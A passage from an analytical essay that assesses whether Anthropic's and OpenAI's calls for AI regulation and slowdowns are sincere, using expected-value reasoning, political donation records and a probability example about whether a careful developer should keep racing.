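More evidence supports the third reading. When Anthropic raised the idea of a coordinated slowdown in June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* that he did not think the call was genuine and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Mowshowitz likewise found in the October filing that Anthropic would on its own accept embedded evaluators but wanted the rest of its pacing plan to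 apply across the industry.

A company risks little by asking for a law that is unlikely to pass. Suppose a rule would set a company back 10 units, and asking for it earns 1 unit of goodwill from staff and the public. If the company's support leads to the rule only 5 percent of the time, its expected loss is half a unit, so it gains by asking even if it would hate the result. Once that chance rises above 10 percent, an insincere company should stop asking. VandeHei and Allen noted that Congress had passed nothing eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The Democrats' victory in the midterms may have made the companies' requests riskier.

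Some evidence shows how AI developers behave when a bill might become law. In 2024, when California's legislature passed a bill on safety testing, OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after winning changes. The governor vetoed it. Both companies backed the Illinois bill in 2026, but it required less than they now say they want.

Election spending also shows what people will pay for. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Brockman and his wife had helped fund Leading the Future, a much larger group that opposes strict state laws and campaigned against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and someone can consistently want national limits and dislike state ones. But he has so far paid to elect people who want fewer rules, which makes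 it harder to believe he meant the proposal he signed in November. Anthropic's donation is some evidence that it does want safeguards, although it came to less than 0.02 percent of the cash the company had in October.

The six-week delay and OpenAI's September pause were probably much more expensive than any of these donations, and neither company needed them just to look responsible. They make pure reputation-seeking an unlikely explanation, though they don't prove that the companies would accept a strict law. For Anthropic, the sincere reading seems the most plausible, though the company has promised far less by itself than it asks of everyone. The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed because its leaders have been vaguer about the rules and Brockman has given political money to opponents of strict state laws.

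### The claim that someone worse would win

Leaders of AI companies give similar reasons for not stopping. Amodei wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In November he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman argue for shared rules so that careful developers don't fall behind.

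This defense doesn't depend on investors or voters, and it can be correct. Suppose that five companies are equally likely to win, and that the chance of disaster is 6 percent if the most careful one wins and 12 percent if any other does. The overall chance of disaster is 10.8 percent. If the careful company quits and the others carry on as before, it rises to 12 percent.

But the others may not carry on as before. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. If the careful company's presence speeds everyone up enough to add more than 1.2 percentage points to the danger, the world would be safer without it. Nobody has measured that effect. Each company also has to be right that it is the careful one, and the people who choose to build AI are likely to be those who underestimate the danger.

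The defense is also better at explaining why a company takes part than why it tries to lead. Amodei says in a footnote that his "Race to the Top", in which responsible companies pull others toward better practices, still works to some extent for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz emphasizes this point. He thinks that Anthropic encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and that its safety practices are not yet good enough to make up for that.

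A company in second place would have less influence over the others, as well as fewer customers, a lower share price and less money for computing power. Amodei can reply that he needs that money to stay close enough to the front to have that influence. If so, investors are partly a means of competing in the race. To learn whether they also change the race's speed, an outsider would have to find a time when Anthropic did not fall back even though it could have done so and kept its influence.
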